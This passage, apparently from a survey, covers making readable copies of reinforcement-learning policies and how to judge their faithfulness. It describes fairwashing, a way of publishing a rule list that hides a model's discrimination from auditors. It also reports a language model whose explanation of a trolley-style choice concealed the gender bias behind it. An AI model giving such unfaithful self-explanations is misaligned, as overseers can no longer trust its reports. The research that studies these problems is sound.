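It is zero for the best action of a teacher that always picks the best one, and negative for worse actions. Their method, EXPLAIN, fits a linear policy by maximising, on average over the recorded states,

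Σ π(a|s) A(s, a) − η Σ (π(a|s) − teacher's probability of a)²

where π(a|s) is the probability that the copy chooses a, both sums run over the actions, and η sets how much plain imitation matters.

Suppose three actions have advantages of 0, −0.1 and −8, and the teacher always picks the first. A copy that picks the second action 10% of the time loses 0.01 in the first sum, and a copy that picks the third action 10% of the time loses 0.8. Both copies have the same imitation term because each differs from the teacher by 10 percentage points. VIPER would give this state a weight of 8 in either case.

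Dispoto and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum task with 100 actions, where the force is 3 × sin(action) and the action ranges from 0 to 4π. Several actions therefore produce almost the same force. Plain imitation penalises the copy for choosing a different but equivalent action, but the advantage term doesn't. With this term, the linear copies had a higher average return and varied less between runs. On a version of Mountain Car with 50 actions, where small errors do little harm, plain imitation was good enough.

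They also copied a trading policy. The linear copy's largest weights amounted to a simple rule: buy if buyers at the best price want more units than sellers offer, and otherwise bet that the price will fall. The rule made money in tests that left out transaction costs, and an expert can easily see why it might work.

EXPLAIN works from a fixed set of recordings and never lets the copy act. This helps when nobody can run the teacher any more, but it means the method learns nothing about states only the copy would reach. The theory behind it limits the resulting loss only very loosely, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, no policy can collect more than 100. Yet if the copy's action probabilities differ from the teacher's by a total of 0.02 in a single state, the bound already allows a loss of 198.

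### A wind farm controller

Weighting decisions by money can also help when the action is a number rather than a choice from a list. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) studied an offshore wind farm in Belgium that sells its forecast output a day ahead. If the farm produces more or less than it sold, it pays or earns a price that depends on whether the grid has a surplus or a shortage. The final price is known only after each 15-minute period. When the grid has a surplus, the farm can often save money by producing less.

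The teacher was a neural policy, and the copy was an Explainable Boosting Machine, here an additive model with extra terms for pairs of inputs. It was fitted to minimise

average of ω × (teacher's setting − copy's setting)²

The weight ω is larger where the policy earned more than a simple price rule would have. Raw profit would have been a poor basis for the weight, because any controller loses money in some periods, for example when the forecast was too high and the price is positive.

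The table shows costs in a simulation with real data from the last six months of 2023, in euros per megawatt of capacity per 15-minute period.

| Controller | Average cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 3.22 | – |
| Price threshold, common in industry | 1.47 | 54% |
| Decision tree, depth 3 | 0.75 | 77% |
| Additive copy, terms chosen with expert input | 0.63 | 80% |
| The same copy, weighted by profit | 0.58 | 82% |
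| Additive copy, all 15 terms | 0.36 | 89% |
| Neural teacher | 0.21 | 93% |

The weighting reduced the remaining cost by about 8%, but choosing the terms by hand raised the cost from 0.36 to 0.63. Bruninx and colleagues accepted this because they wanted an operator to be able to justify every effect. In the full copy, for instance, a farm that had produced more than it sold so far in the period would raise its output further. That makes sense as part of a deliberate strategy, but the surplus may also come from a forecast error, and the farm would then be acting on that error. They replaced this term with one that takes the forecast error into account.

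The profit-weighted copy explains only 57% of the variation in the teacher's settings, the same as the unweighted copy. It still achieves most of the savings, so many of the differences between copy and teacher must have little effect on savings.

The copy also revealed that the teacher cut output unusually sharply when the estimated price was between −150 and −200 euros per megawatt-hour, and less sharply when it was even lower. Bruninx and colleagues checked the market data and found that prices in this range were more likely to stay negative until the end of the period. They suspect this is because other producers react only to lower prices. Nobody has run the controller on the actual wind farm.

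### Searching for a program near the teacher

Programs lack the standard fitting software that trees and additive models have. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) introduces *neurally directed program search*, which uses the teacher to guide a search for a program, and applies it to a simulated racing car.

A person first writes a *sketch*, a grammar that restricts what programs may look like. For the car, a program could use if-then-else statements to switch between PID controllers. A PID controller computes its output from the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change. The search then works as follows:

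1. Record a lap driven by the neural teacher.
2. Find several programs whose outputs are close to the teacher's on these inputs, let each one drive, and start from the one with the highest reward.
3. Let the current program drive, and add some of the inputs it meets, labelled with the teacher's actions.
4. List programs with a similar structure, starting with short ones, and tune their numbers with Bayesian optimisation. Keep the program with the smallest total distance from the teacher's outputs.
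5. Repeat from step 3 until the reward stops improving.

Matching the trained policy's outputs is easier than optimizing reward directly, because the software can compare outputs one input at a time without driving a lap for every candidate program. The software still uses reward to choose the starting program and decide when to stop.

The program found for the accelerator is, in simplified notation:

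    if track position is between -0.001 and 0.001:
        target = 0.44
    else:
        target = 0.40
    acceleration = 3.97 × (target - rpm)
                 + 0.01 × (sum of target - rpm over the last 5 readings)
                 + 48.79 × (previous rpm - rpm)

Here rpm is the engine speed on the simulator's scale, and track position is the distance from the centre line. If the engine speed has been steady at 0.42, the program returns about +0.08 on the centre line and −0.08 elsewhere. If it has just risen from 0.41 to 0.42, the last term contributes −0.49, which outweighs the rest. A reader can see that the program mostly resists sudden changes in engine speed, and that it uses only 2 of the 29 available sensors.

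The program completed laps, but the search needed the teacher to find it. The program earned reward more slowly than the neural policy, and Bastani and colleagues point out that programs from this method did worse than neural networks even on CartPole.

### Rules for continuous actions

*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) combines decision trees with formulas for policies with continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint. An ordinary tree has one fixed action per leaf, so it needs many leaves to approximate a force that varies smoothly. ORCAID puts a linear formula in each leaf and lets a branch test a weighted sum of inputs. It then merges neighbouring leaves if one formula fits both almost as well, and drops inputs that make little difference.

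For Mountain Car, the explicit function consists of two rules, and three tests determine which one applies. The first rule returns the force 0.8p + 0.4, and the second returns 0.6p − 0.5v − 0.9, where p and v are position and velocity rescaled to between 0 and 1. At p = 0.5 and v = 0.5, the first gives a force of 0.8 to the right and the second gives a force of 0.85 to the left. Together, the rules performed as well as the neural policy they were copied from.

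To limit drift, ORCAID adds small random changes to states from the teacher's recordings and has the teacher label the results, so the first copy is trained on some states off the teacher's path. It then runs the DAgger loop, keeping only states where the copy and teacher differ substantially. On eight of nine control tasks, its copies kept at least as much of the teacher's return as ordinary trees and two other rule learners did. On the ninth, HalfCheetah, which has 17 inputs and 6 joint forces, the rule learner Cubist scored slightly higher with a larger model, though the difference was within the margin of error.

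### Shapley values and decision boundaries

SILVER, a 2025 method, fits its copy to states near the trained policy's decision boundaries. It looks for them using Shapley values, which assign each input a share of the policy's output.

Suppose a Mountain Car policy pushes right with probability 1.0 in the current state, compared with 0.5 on average over all the states it visits. The average is 0.9 over visited states with the current velocity, and 0.6 over those with the current position. Learning the velocity first raises the average from 0.5 to 0.9, and learning it after the position raises it from 0.6 to 1.0. Both gains are 0.4, so their average, the Shapley value of velocity, is also 0.4. For position, both gains are 0.1, so its Shapley value is 0.1. The two values add up to 0.5, the difference between the probability in the current state and the average over all visited states.

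With n inputs, the same average runs over every order in which the inputs could become known:

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C with i) − v(C)]

The sum covers every set C of inputs that doesn't include i, |C| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(C) is the policy's average output when only those inputs are known. The factor in the first brackets is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in C come before i.

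The version of SILVER in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* computes a list of these values for each recorded state. It groups the lists into one cluster per action and finds the midpoint between each pair of clusters. It then maps each midpoint back to a state and fits the copy to these states. The original SILVER handled only two actions and inferred the states' labels from the clusters. The newer version takes the labels from the teacher because distances between clusters become ambiguous with more actions.

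This is a fragile way to find a boundary. States with similar credits can have different actions, so a midpoint between clusters may lie well inside one action's region. The method also produces very few points. For the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has 9 actions, it produced 36 points to describe a policy with 16 inputs.

Its successor, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), drops the boundary points and uses behavioural cloning, fitting the copy to all the states the teacher visits in the recorded episodes, labelled with the teacher's actions. It still computes Shapley values to show which inputs mattered, but they do not affect the copy.

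### A fitted boundary for Lunar Lander

One of ReShap's copies controls the craft in Lunar Lander. It computes a linear score for each of four actions and picks the highest. If the craft is upright, above the landing pad and moving straight up or down with its legs off the ground, six of the eight inputs are zero. The scores reduce to:

    do nothing   =  0.137 +  6.66  × height + 37.1 × vertical speed
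    left engine  =  0.318 +  5.51  × height + 14.7 × vertical speed
    main engine  = -3.41  - 11.5   × height - 61.9 × vertical speed
    right engine =  2.95  -  0.643 × height + 10.1 × vertical speed

Vertical speed is negative when the craft is falling. At a height of 0.5, the scores are:

| Vertical speed | Do nothing | Left engine | Main engine | Right engine | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
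| 0 | 3.47 | 3.07 | −9.16 | 2.63 | Do nothing |
| −0.05 | 1.61 | 2.34 | −6.07 | 2.12 | Left engine |
| −0.12 | −0.99 | 1.31 | −1.73 | 1.42 | Right engine |
| −0.20 | −3.95 | 0.13 | 3.22 | 0.61 | Main engine |

The boundary for the main engine is where its score equals that of the right engine, the next best action at this height. Setting the two equal gives

speed of fall = 0.088 + 0.151 × height

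or about 0.164 at a height of 0.5. The copy therefore tolerates a faster fall higher up and brakes earlier near the ground, as a pilot would. Above a height of about 0.56, the left engine becomes the next best action, and the boundary follows a different line.

Comparing the wrong pair of actions gives a misleading picture of where the copy switches between them. The scores for "main engine" and "do nothing" are equal at a fall speed of about 0.13, but the copy fires a side engine there, so its action doesn't change at that point. The side engines' scores are close, and a tilt of just 0.01 shifts them by about 0.42 in opposite directions, so firing one on an upright craft is less odd than it looks.

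Shapley values identified vertical speed as the most influential input for this teacher, which fits the large coefficients. A reader needs the scores to see where the main engine comes on, because the Shapley values don't show this.

This copy kept 99.1% of its teacher's return, compared with 81.8% for a decision tree. A third copy used linear regression to predict the action's number, from 0 to 3, and rounded the result. That treats the main engine (2) as halfway between the left engine (1) and the right engine (3), and the craft crashed. Qian and colleagues attribute the crashes to errors that build up over an episode. The copy never acts during ReShap's training, so it has no chance to correct them.

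For another Lunar Lander teacher, the tree picked the same action as the teacher in 78.0% of states, and the scoring copy did so in 73.0%. But the tree earned only 45.6% of the teacher's return, while the scoring copy earned 198.4%. Choosing the copy with higher agreement would therefore have meant choosing the one that was worse at landing safely.

ReShap's results on Atari games are less useful to a reader. Its trees nearly matched their teachers on Ms. Pac-Man, but the trees test conditions such as "feature 13 ≤ 0.81", where the features come from a neural network and have no known meaning. The published diagrams show trees cut to a depth of three, while the reported scores are for the full trees.

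### Copying people's decisions

The teacher can also be a person, such as a doctor, but then most of the procedure can't be used. Nobody can let a half-trained copy treat patients and then ask the doctor to label the resulting cases. The doctor's decisions also depend on what they concluded from earlier visits, and the records don't contain those conclusions.

Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining by Imitating*, address this with INTERPOLE, which learns a decision boundary over beliefs. They used records of 1,737 people in an Alzheimer's study, who had a visit every six months. At each visit the doctor either ordered an MRI scan or didn't. INTERPOLE assumes that the doctor holds a belief b, consisting of three probabilities: that the patient is functioning normally, has mild impairment or has dementia. After action a and test result z, the belief becomes

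new b(s′) ∝ Σ b(s) × T(s′ | s, a) × O(z | a, s′)

where the sum runs over the patient's possible previous states s. T is how likely the doctor thinks a change from s to s′ is, O is how likely they think the result would be in state s′, and ∝ means that the three results are rescaled to add up to 1. Each action also has a centre μ, a point in the same space of beliefs, and the doctor tends to choose the action whose centre is nearest:

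probability of action a ∝ exp(−η × squared distance from b to μₐ)

Increasing η makes the choice less random, until it is nearly certain. The boundary between two actions is the line of beliefs equally far from both centres.

For example, if the centre for "order a scan" is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the centre for "no scan" is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and η = 10, the boundary is where the doctor considers normal functioning and mild impairment equally likely. At a belief of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the squared distances to the "order a scan" and "no scan" centres are 0.14 and 0.06, so the probability of a scan is about 31%. Suppose a scan takes place and shows shrinkage that the doctor expects in 10% of normal patients, 50% of those with mild impairment and 80% of those with dementia. If the patient's condition hasn't changed, the belief moves to about (0.15, 0.61, 0.24), and the probability of ordering another scan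 at the next visit rises to about 97%.

INTERPOLE fits T, O, η, the centres and the starting belief together, choosing the combination that makes the recorded actions and results most likely. T and O describe the doctor's apparent beliefs, which may be wrong. Hüyük and colleagues simulated a doctor who underestimated how often a test misses the disease and declared patients healthy at about 90% confidence. INTERPOLE recovered the 90% threshold. A method that first estimated the test's true accuracy gave a threshold of about 70%, because it used that accuracy in place of the doctor's mistaken belief.

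In INTERPOLE's analysis of the Alzheimer's records, 6.5% of patients appeared to have received a scan later than the usual pattern would imply, and 19% of scans may have been unnecessary because no result would have changed the doctor's belief much. These figures are reliable only if the model is, and it predicts the doctors' choices poorly, scoring 0.60 on a standard measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. An opaque neural network scored 0.61, so the readable model predicted almost as well here, but the records may lack much of the information the doctors were responding to.

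Hüyük and colleagues also showed the results to nine clinicians. All nine preferred the sequence of beliefs to the raw list of tests and results, and seven preferred decision boundaries to a description of the doctor's apparent goals. The survey measured preference, so it doesn't show whether the clinicians could use the boundaries to predict what a doctor would do.

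## What it means for a copy to be faithful

In ReShap's tests on one Lunar Lander teacher, a decision tree picked the teacher's action more often than a scoring formula did, but the formula landed the craft far better. Which of the two is the more faithful copy depends on what "faithful" means. Papers on distillation use the word for at least four different claims:

- *Agreement on recorded states*: the copy picks the teacher's action on states from the teacher's own episodes.
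- *Agreement on the copy's own states*: the copy picks the action the teacher would have picked on the states it reaches when it acts by itself.
- *Equal return*: the copy collects as much reward as the teacher.
- *Agreement on unfamiliar inputs*: the copy picks the teacher's action on inputs unlike any that either of them has met.

When actions come from a list, the usual measure of agreement is

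fidelity = (1/|X|) × Σ [copy(x) = teacher(x)]

The sum runs over a set X of |X| inputs, and the bracket is 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 otherwise. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), for example, computes this measure on 20,000 state-action pairs not used to fit the copy.

Fidelity, the share of tested states in which a copy chooses the same action as its teacher, depends as much on which states are tested as on the copy. If a copy matches its teacher on 780 of 1,000 difficult states, its fidelity is 78%. Adding 9,000 easy states, where any sensible policy would choose the same action, raises the figure to 97.8% although neither policy has changed. With continuous actions, exact equality is too strict, because forces of 0.800 and 0.801 would count as a disagreement, so researchers usually report an average difference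 between the actions instead.

### How the four claims come apart

The table shows four invented copies. None of the four claims is enough to guarantee the other three.

| Copy | Recorded states | Copy's own states | Return | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car that drifts out of its lane | 99% agreement | Low agreement | Much lower | Different |
| Robot that steps into a pit | 95% | 99.5% | Zero | Same |
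| Robot that runs its laps backwards | 0% | 0% | Equal | Different |
| Robot that follows the wall | 100% | 100% | Equal | Different |

The car leaves the road because no recording shows how to get back into the lane.

Suppose a robot has to walk 20 steps to a goal in an episode of at most 200 steps. Its policy is a copy that differs from its teacher only in the start state, where the copy steps into a pit. The two policies agree everywhere else, even on unfamiliar inputs. Both would wait in the pit, so they agree on 199 of the copy's 200 steps, but the copy never reaches the goal.

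Suppose a robot earns a reward for each lap of a circular track, in either direction. The teacher runs clockwise and the copy runs anticlockwise at the same speed, so they earn the same reward while moving in opposite directions.

In every recording, the goal was in the top right corner, and following the wall leads there. The teacher heads for the goal wherever it is, so the wall follower and the teacher behave differently once someone moves the goal.

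A copy that matched a deterministic teacher on every state the teacher can reach would visit the same states and earn the same return. Real copies fall short of 100% agreement, and recordings contain only a sample of the states the teacher can reach.

### What 98% agreement adds up to

Suppose a copy agrees with its teacher on 98% of steps, its disagreements are independent, and an episode lasts 200 steps. The average episode then contains four disagreements, and the chance of an episode with none is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. For half of all episodes to have no disagreements, the copy would have to agree on about 99.65% of steps.

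Independence is a rough assumption, since errors tend to cluster. Overall agreement would still be 98% if the copy disagreed with the teacher on 20% of decisions in a tenth of the episodes and matched it throughout the rest.

How much a disagreement matters depends on whether the copy recovers. The next table shows the average number of steps off course for two extremes, again with independent errors at a rate of 2%. One copy is back on course at the next step after every mistake, and the other never recovers from its first.

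| Episode length | Recovers at once | Never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 12.8 |
| 200 | 4 | 152 |

Doubling the episode from 20 steps to 40 doubles the damage for the copy that recovers, but multiplies it by about 3.5 for the copy that doesn't. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost of copying from recordings can grow with the square of the episode length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

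cost of copy ≤ cost of teacher + T²ε

Here T is the number of steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and ε is the copy's error rate on the teacher's states. One factor of T comes from the T chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the up to T steps that the mistake can spoil. With an error rate of 0.01%, the bound allows an extra cost of 4 over 200 steps and 16 over 400. With an error rate of 2%, it allows 800 over 200 steps, which rules nothing out because the whole episode can cost at most 200. On some tasks, the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

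A better bound holds if ε is the error rate on the copy's own states:

cost of copy ≤ cost of teacher + uTε

The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. It corresponds to the largest weight that VIPER would give to any state. If u is 3, an error rate of 2% over 200 steps adds at most 12. This bound is the theoretical case for the DAgger loop, which trains the copy on states it reaches itself. Where a mistake is irreversible, as in the pit, u can be as large as T, and the loop loses its advantage.

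Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a copy trained on recordings can avoid a shortfall that grows quadratically with episode length. If training penalises the copy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the teacher's action, its shortfall against a deterministic teacher grows at most in proportion to episode length. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the shortfall didn't grow with length.

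However, these results assume that the copy's form can represent the teacher exactly. A tree with 30 leaves generally can't match a network with thousands of weights, so most readable copies break this assumption. Rohatgi and Block (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that without it, the copy's error can exceed that of the best policy of its form by a factor that grows with episode length, and that no method that trains only on predicting the next step avoids this.

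Copying errors can be even worse when actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that if a copy learns only from recordings, its errors can grow exponentially with episode length, even in systems that look harmless. Such a copy avoids this when the recordings are spread widely enough around the teacher's usual path. ORCAID's small random changes to recorded states presumably help for the same reason.

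### Copies that outlast their teacher

These bounds limit how much worse a copy can be than its teacher, but a copy can also be better. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) found this on a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 power lines. A controller can relieve an overloaded line by changing how a substation connects its equipment, and has 219 such actions to choose from. The teacher was a neural policy, and the copies were a decision tree with 100 leaves and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 larger trees.

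To collect training examples, Dmitruka and Freivalds kept only states in which some line carried more than 85% of its limit. They drew three actions for each state from the teacher's probabilities, so the same state could appear with contradictory labels. They then ran every controller in 100 new episodes of up to 6,048 five-minute steps, or three weeks.

| Controller | Picks the teacher's most likely action | Episodes that lasted three weeks | Average steps survived |
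|---|---|---|---|
| No action | – | 3 | 1,584 |
| Neural teacher | – | 37 | 3,884 |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 59 | 4,728 |
| Random forest | 63.3% | 59 | 4,728 |

The copies control better than the teacher, so they cannot have the same policy. The forest agreed with the teacher much less often than the tree did, yet the forest and the tree survived equally long, so agreement didn't predict performance here.

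The copies also depend on different inputs than the teacher does. Shuffling the readings for the load on one line hurt the teacher's predictions most, while shuffling a variable for how one piece of equipment is connected hurt the copies' most. An engineer who read the tree to learn what the network responds to would get the wrong answer.

Dmitruka and Freivalds offer several reasons for the improvement. The teacher had not fully converged and still chose partly at random among actions of similar probability, whereas the tree always takes the same action in the same state. The tree also used all its leaves for stressed states. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. Having the teacher always take its most likely action would show how much of the gain comes from removing the randomness.

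A higher return can come with new risks. In one episode that it completed, the tree briefly loaded a line above 120% of its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, but they reduce the safety margin.

A copy can match its teacher's success rate and still behave differently. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree copied from a pole-balancing policy succeeded in all 50 test episodes of 1,000 steps each. The teacher varied its force smoothly, while the tree jumped rapidly between a few fixed levels. This difference doesn't show up in the success rate, but it would probably affect a real motor.

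### Equal scores on recordings, no successes in action

In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, Jia (2026) compressed a general-purpose robot policy from 12 layers to 8, keeping 86% of its parameters. The case is relevant to how we measure any copy, because the same checks could also mislead for a tree. It doesn't show whether trees or formulas make good copies, since this copy is itself a neural network.

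Jia first tested both networks on 600 recorded robot episodes that neither had trained on. The copy predicted the gripper's action with 99.6% of the teacher's accuracy, and its error in the direction of movement was the same as the teacher's. Jia then tested both networks on controlling a simulated arm to put an aubergine in a basket. The teacher succeeded in 40 of 72 trials and the copy in none.

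A copy can match its teacher's accuracy and still make different predictions. If two networks each predict whether a gripper is open or closed with 90% accuracy, they could agree on anywhere from 80% to 100% of cases. The recordings also came from settings other than the simulated task, so even full agreement on them would not have tested the copy in the states it reaches itself.

A set of 24 trials with detailed logs shows where the copy failed:

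| Stage reached | Teacher | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Moved the object | 20 | 18 |
| Grasped it | 20 | 11 |
| Kept hold of it | 19 | 11 |
| Brought it to the basket | 15 | 0 |

The copy tended to command less upward movement than the teacher, especially late in an episode. Adding a fixed upward correction to every command never produced more than one success in 36 trials. Blocking downward commands once the gripper began to close produced at most two successes. The copy still had no successes after more training on the original data, or after recordings from a closely related data set were added, although the added recordings brought its overall rate of closing the gripper much nearer to the teacher's.

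Jia then replaced half of the training data with 324 successful teacher episodes from the simulator. On layouts absent from those episodes, the repaired copy succeeded in 18 of 36 trials and the teacher in 17. An otherwise identical training run without the replacement stayed at zero or one successes. Eight layers were therefore enough for the task. The new data differed from the old in several ways, such as showing the simulator's images and including only successful attempts, so it is uncertain which difference mattered.

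This result covers one task and one family of networks, and Jia does not suggest that every compressed policy fails this way. But 24 trials in action revealed a failure that 600 recordings had not, which is a good reason to always run a few trials.

### Return lost on the way to a readable tree

The SYMPOL experiments provide the most direct measurements of how much return a policy loses when it is converted into a readable tree. Marton and colleagues compared the return of each trained model with the return of the tree that people would read. Some of these trees were copies of a network, made with a version of the DAgger loop. Others were smooth trees during training and were made hard afterward. SYMPOL needs no conversion, so its two returns come from separate evaluations of the same kind of tree.

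| Task | Network → tree of depth 5 | Network → tree of depth 8 | Smooth tree → hard tree | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, continuous forces | 95 → 97 | 95 → 96 | −4 → −10 | 87 → 94 |
| CartPole | 500 → 446 | 500 → 476 | 500 → 128 | 500 → 500 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −71 → −97 | −71 → −75 | −89 → −205 | −79 → −80 |
| Lunar Lander | 256 → −197 | 256 → −150 | −91 → −221 | −9 → −57 |
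| Pendulum | −169 → −1,251 | −169 → −854 | −295 → −1,343 | −305 → −323 |

The SYMPOL column indicates how noisy the returns are. SYMPOL's return on Lunar Lander fell by 48 points even though its policy had not been converted, so a change of that size means little. The copied trees lost more than 400 points on the same task, which noise can't explain. They lost nothing on Mountain Car, as expected, since a rule with two leaves already solves that task.

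Marton and colleagues summarise the losses with *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, where anything above 0.8 counts as large. The average over the five tasks was 3.4 for copies of depth 5, 2.5 for copies of depth 8, 3.1 for the hardened trees and about zero for SYMPOL. Much of these averages comes from Pendulum, where the loss for copies of depth 5 was 13.1. VIPER did no better than the simpler loop, scoring 457 and 480 on CartPole at the two depths. Its earlier perfect score was on an easier version of the task that ends after 200 steps instead of 500.

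Much of the loss seems to come from the size limit. The copies of depth 5 had about 60 nodes on average. Ringer and Tokic allowed trees of up to 1,024 nodes, and their copy of a different Lunar Lander teacher had an average return of 233, compared with the teacher's 149. On HalfCheetah, even a larger tree returned only 5,023, compared with the teacher's 8,898.

### A faithful-looking rule list that hides discrimination

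The gaps between copy and teacher described so far have been accidents, but a company can also create one on purpose. Suppose a lender's opaque model treats women worse than men and the lender has to explain its decisions. Many rule lists agree with the model in most cases, and the lender can publish whichever one looks fairest. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, named this practice and built a program that automates it.

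They measure unfairness as the difference between the shares of two groups that get the favourable decision. The program searches for rule lists that minimise

(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

where β sets how much a fair appearance matters and λ keeps the list short. It returns many good lists, and the user picks one.

On the census data about who earns more than $50,000, the selected rule list agreed with the original model on 90.8% of people, but its unfairness was 0.058, compared with 0.13 for the original. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important input for the original model and the least important for the rule list.

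High agreement is a weak safeguard because a rule list can match most of a model's decisions and still hide much of the difference in approval rates between two groups. If a model approves 300 of 1,000 men and 170 of 1,000 women, the difference is 0.13. A rule list that approves 36 fewer men and 36 more women shows a difference of only 0.058. It disagrees with the model on 72 of 2,000 people, so its fidelity is 96.4%. A list with 93.5% fidelity could hide the whole difference. If the disadvantaged group makes up a tenth of the people and the approval rates are the same, changing 1.3% of all decisions is enough to hide it.

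In a follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) produced linear classifiers with less than half the original models' unfairness on four data sets, and with fidelity above 92%, 96%, 81% and 90%. The fidelity of these explanations was about the same for people they were not designed for and for updated versions of the models, so looking for a drop in fidelity is not a reliable way to detect them. A more promising check is to compute the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity explanations. If the range is wide, a single fair-looking explanation is poor evidence that the model is fair.

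### When a shallow tree can match at all

Some decision functions have no small faithful copy, however honest the person who makes it. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, asked when a shallow tree can match a yes-or-no function. They fix the kind of test a tree may use, such as "which side of this straight line is the point on?", and count the depth of the tree. For ordinary families of simple tests, they prove that exactly one of three things is true:

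1. For some distributions of inputs, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the function.
2. Trees can get as close as anyone likes, but no formula based on the desired accuracy limits the depth they need.
3. A single fixed depth is enough for every distribution of inputs and every level of accuracy.

Surprisingly, no function needs trees that keep growing slowly and predictably as the accuracy rises. Any function with a guarantee of slow, predictable growth needs only a fixed depth.

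A disc illustrates these cases. The function returns "yes" for points inside a circle of radius 1. If every test uses only the horizontal position, a tree can't separate a point inside the circle from a point directly above it that lies outside, which is the first case. If the tests can use any straight line, a tree can surround the disc with a polygon, but the polygon needs more and more sides if the inputs get closer and closer to the circle, which is the second case.

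In the third case, no inputs fall in a gap around the disc. With a gap of 0.1, an octagon fits between the disc and the outer edge of the gap, so eight tests classify every input correctly. With a gap of 0.01, the polygon needs 23 sides. The depth is fixed in both cases, but a narrower gap requires a greater depth.

Physical systems rarely have a gap between the states that call for one action and the states that call for another. A lander that speeds up as it falls passes through speeds close to the one at which the main engine should fire. A small decision tree that copies the policy will pick the wrong action for some states near this boundary, and the practical question is how much those mistakes reduce its performance.

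The theory doesn't settle that, since it covers single decisions and counts every error equally. It also proves that a tree exists but gives no way to find it. In the third case, the right tree can depend on the distribution of inputs, which for a policy depends on the tree that is acting.

### If the explicit function is the one that acts

If the explicit function makes the decisions, the system's safety no longer depends on how faithfully the function copies a teacher. The lender's applicants would then face the rule list's unfairness of 0.058. A proof about a tree would apply to the controller itself, whereas a proof about a copy applies to the network only where the two agree.

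Outsiders can check whether a rule list makes the decisions much more easily than whether it explains them well. An explanation may miss some cases, but a rule list that makes the decisions must match all of them. If the lender claimed that its list, which matches 90.8% of decisions, was the real decision function, an auditor checking 50 random cases would have a more than 99% chance of finding a mismatch.

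A function can still be unsafe when it is in charge. The power-grid tree was in full control when it overloaded a line. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend fixed limits on the function's actions and a cautious fallback for unfamiliar situations. They treat the function as a candidate controller that must pass its own tests before it is approved.

Unfamiliar inputs remain a problem even when a tree is trained without a teacher and there is no copying error. Marton and colleagues trained a SYMPOL tree this way to cross a small grid with lava, where the goal was always in the top right corner. The tree solved the task consistently, but reading it showed that it had learned only to avoid lava and keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall. It got stuck when the researchers moved the goal and the lava.

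The neural policies made the same mistake, but a reader could see it in the tree before anyone moved the goal. A new tree trained on random layouts solved those as well. Spotting a mistake by reading the tree depends on the tree being small. Even the smaller of the two tree sizes in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* has about 1,800 tests per agent, and a person is unlikely to notice a wall-following rule among that many.

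Fidelity also remains important when the teacher is the best available statement of what people want. A hospital that copies an experienced doctor's decisions has no reward function to show whether a departure from them is an improvement. The same is true when copying a controller that a regulator approved after years of operation. In the power grid, the copy disagreed with the teacher in 22% of stressed states, and 100 simulated episodes were enough to show that this did no harm on average. Without such a test, someone has to examine each disagreement as a possible error.

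## When a language model states its own decision rule

Fitting a copy takes many recorded decisions. With a language model, a researcher can take a shortcut and ask what rule it uses. The answer may be a sentence, a ranking or a list of numerical weights, and it can look just like an explicit decision function. But the stated rule is only a description, because the network still makes the decisions, unlike when a language model writes code to act in its place.

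A simple way to test a stated rule is to apply it to another case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model let the car carry on, and explained that it avoids active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. Both choices spared the women, which the model didn't mention in its explanation.

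Explanations this misleading seem to be a minority. In the same study, self-explanations generally helped other models predict what the explaining model would do. They led every predictor to the wrong answer in about 7% of cases for leading models and about 15% for two small models.

### Estimating the weights behind the choices

A rule made of numbers allows a finer test. Suppose a model chooses between two condos, A and B, that differ in five attributes. For each attribute, let d be A's value minus B's, divided by the attribute's range. The test assumes that

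log-odds of choosing A = constant + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄ + w₅d₅

where log-odds of zero mean a 50% chance. *Logistic regression* finds the weights w that best fit the model's recorded choices. The researcher then asks the model for its weights in a separate conversation and compares the two lists.

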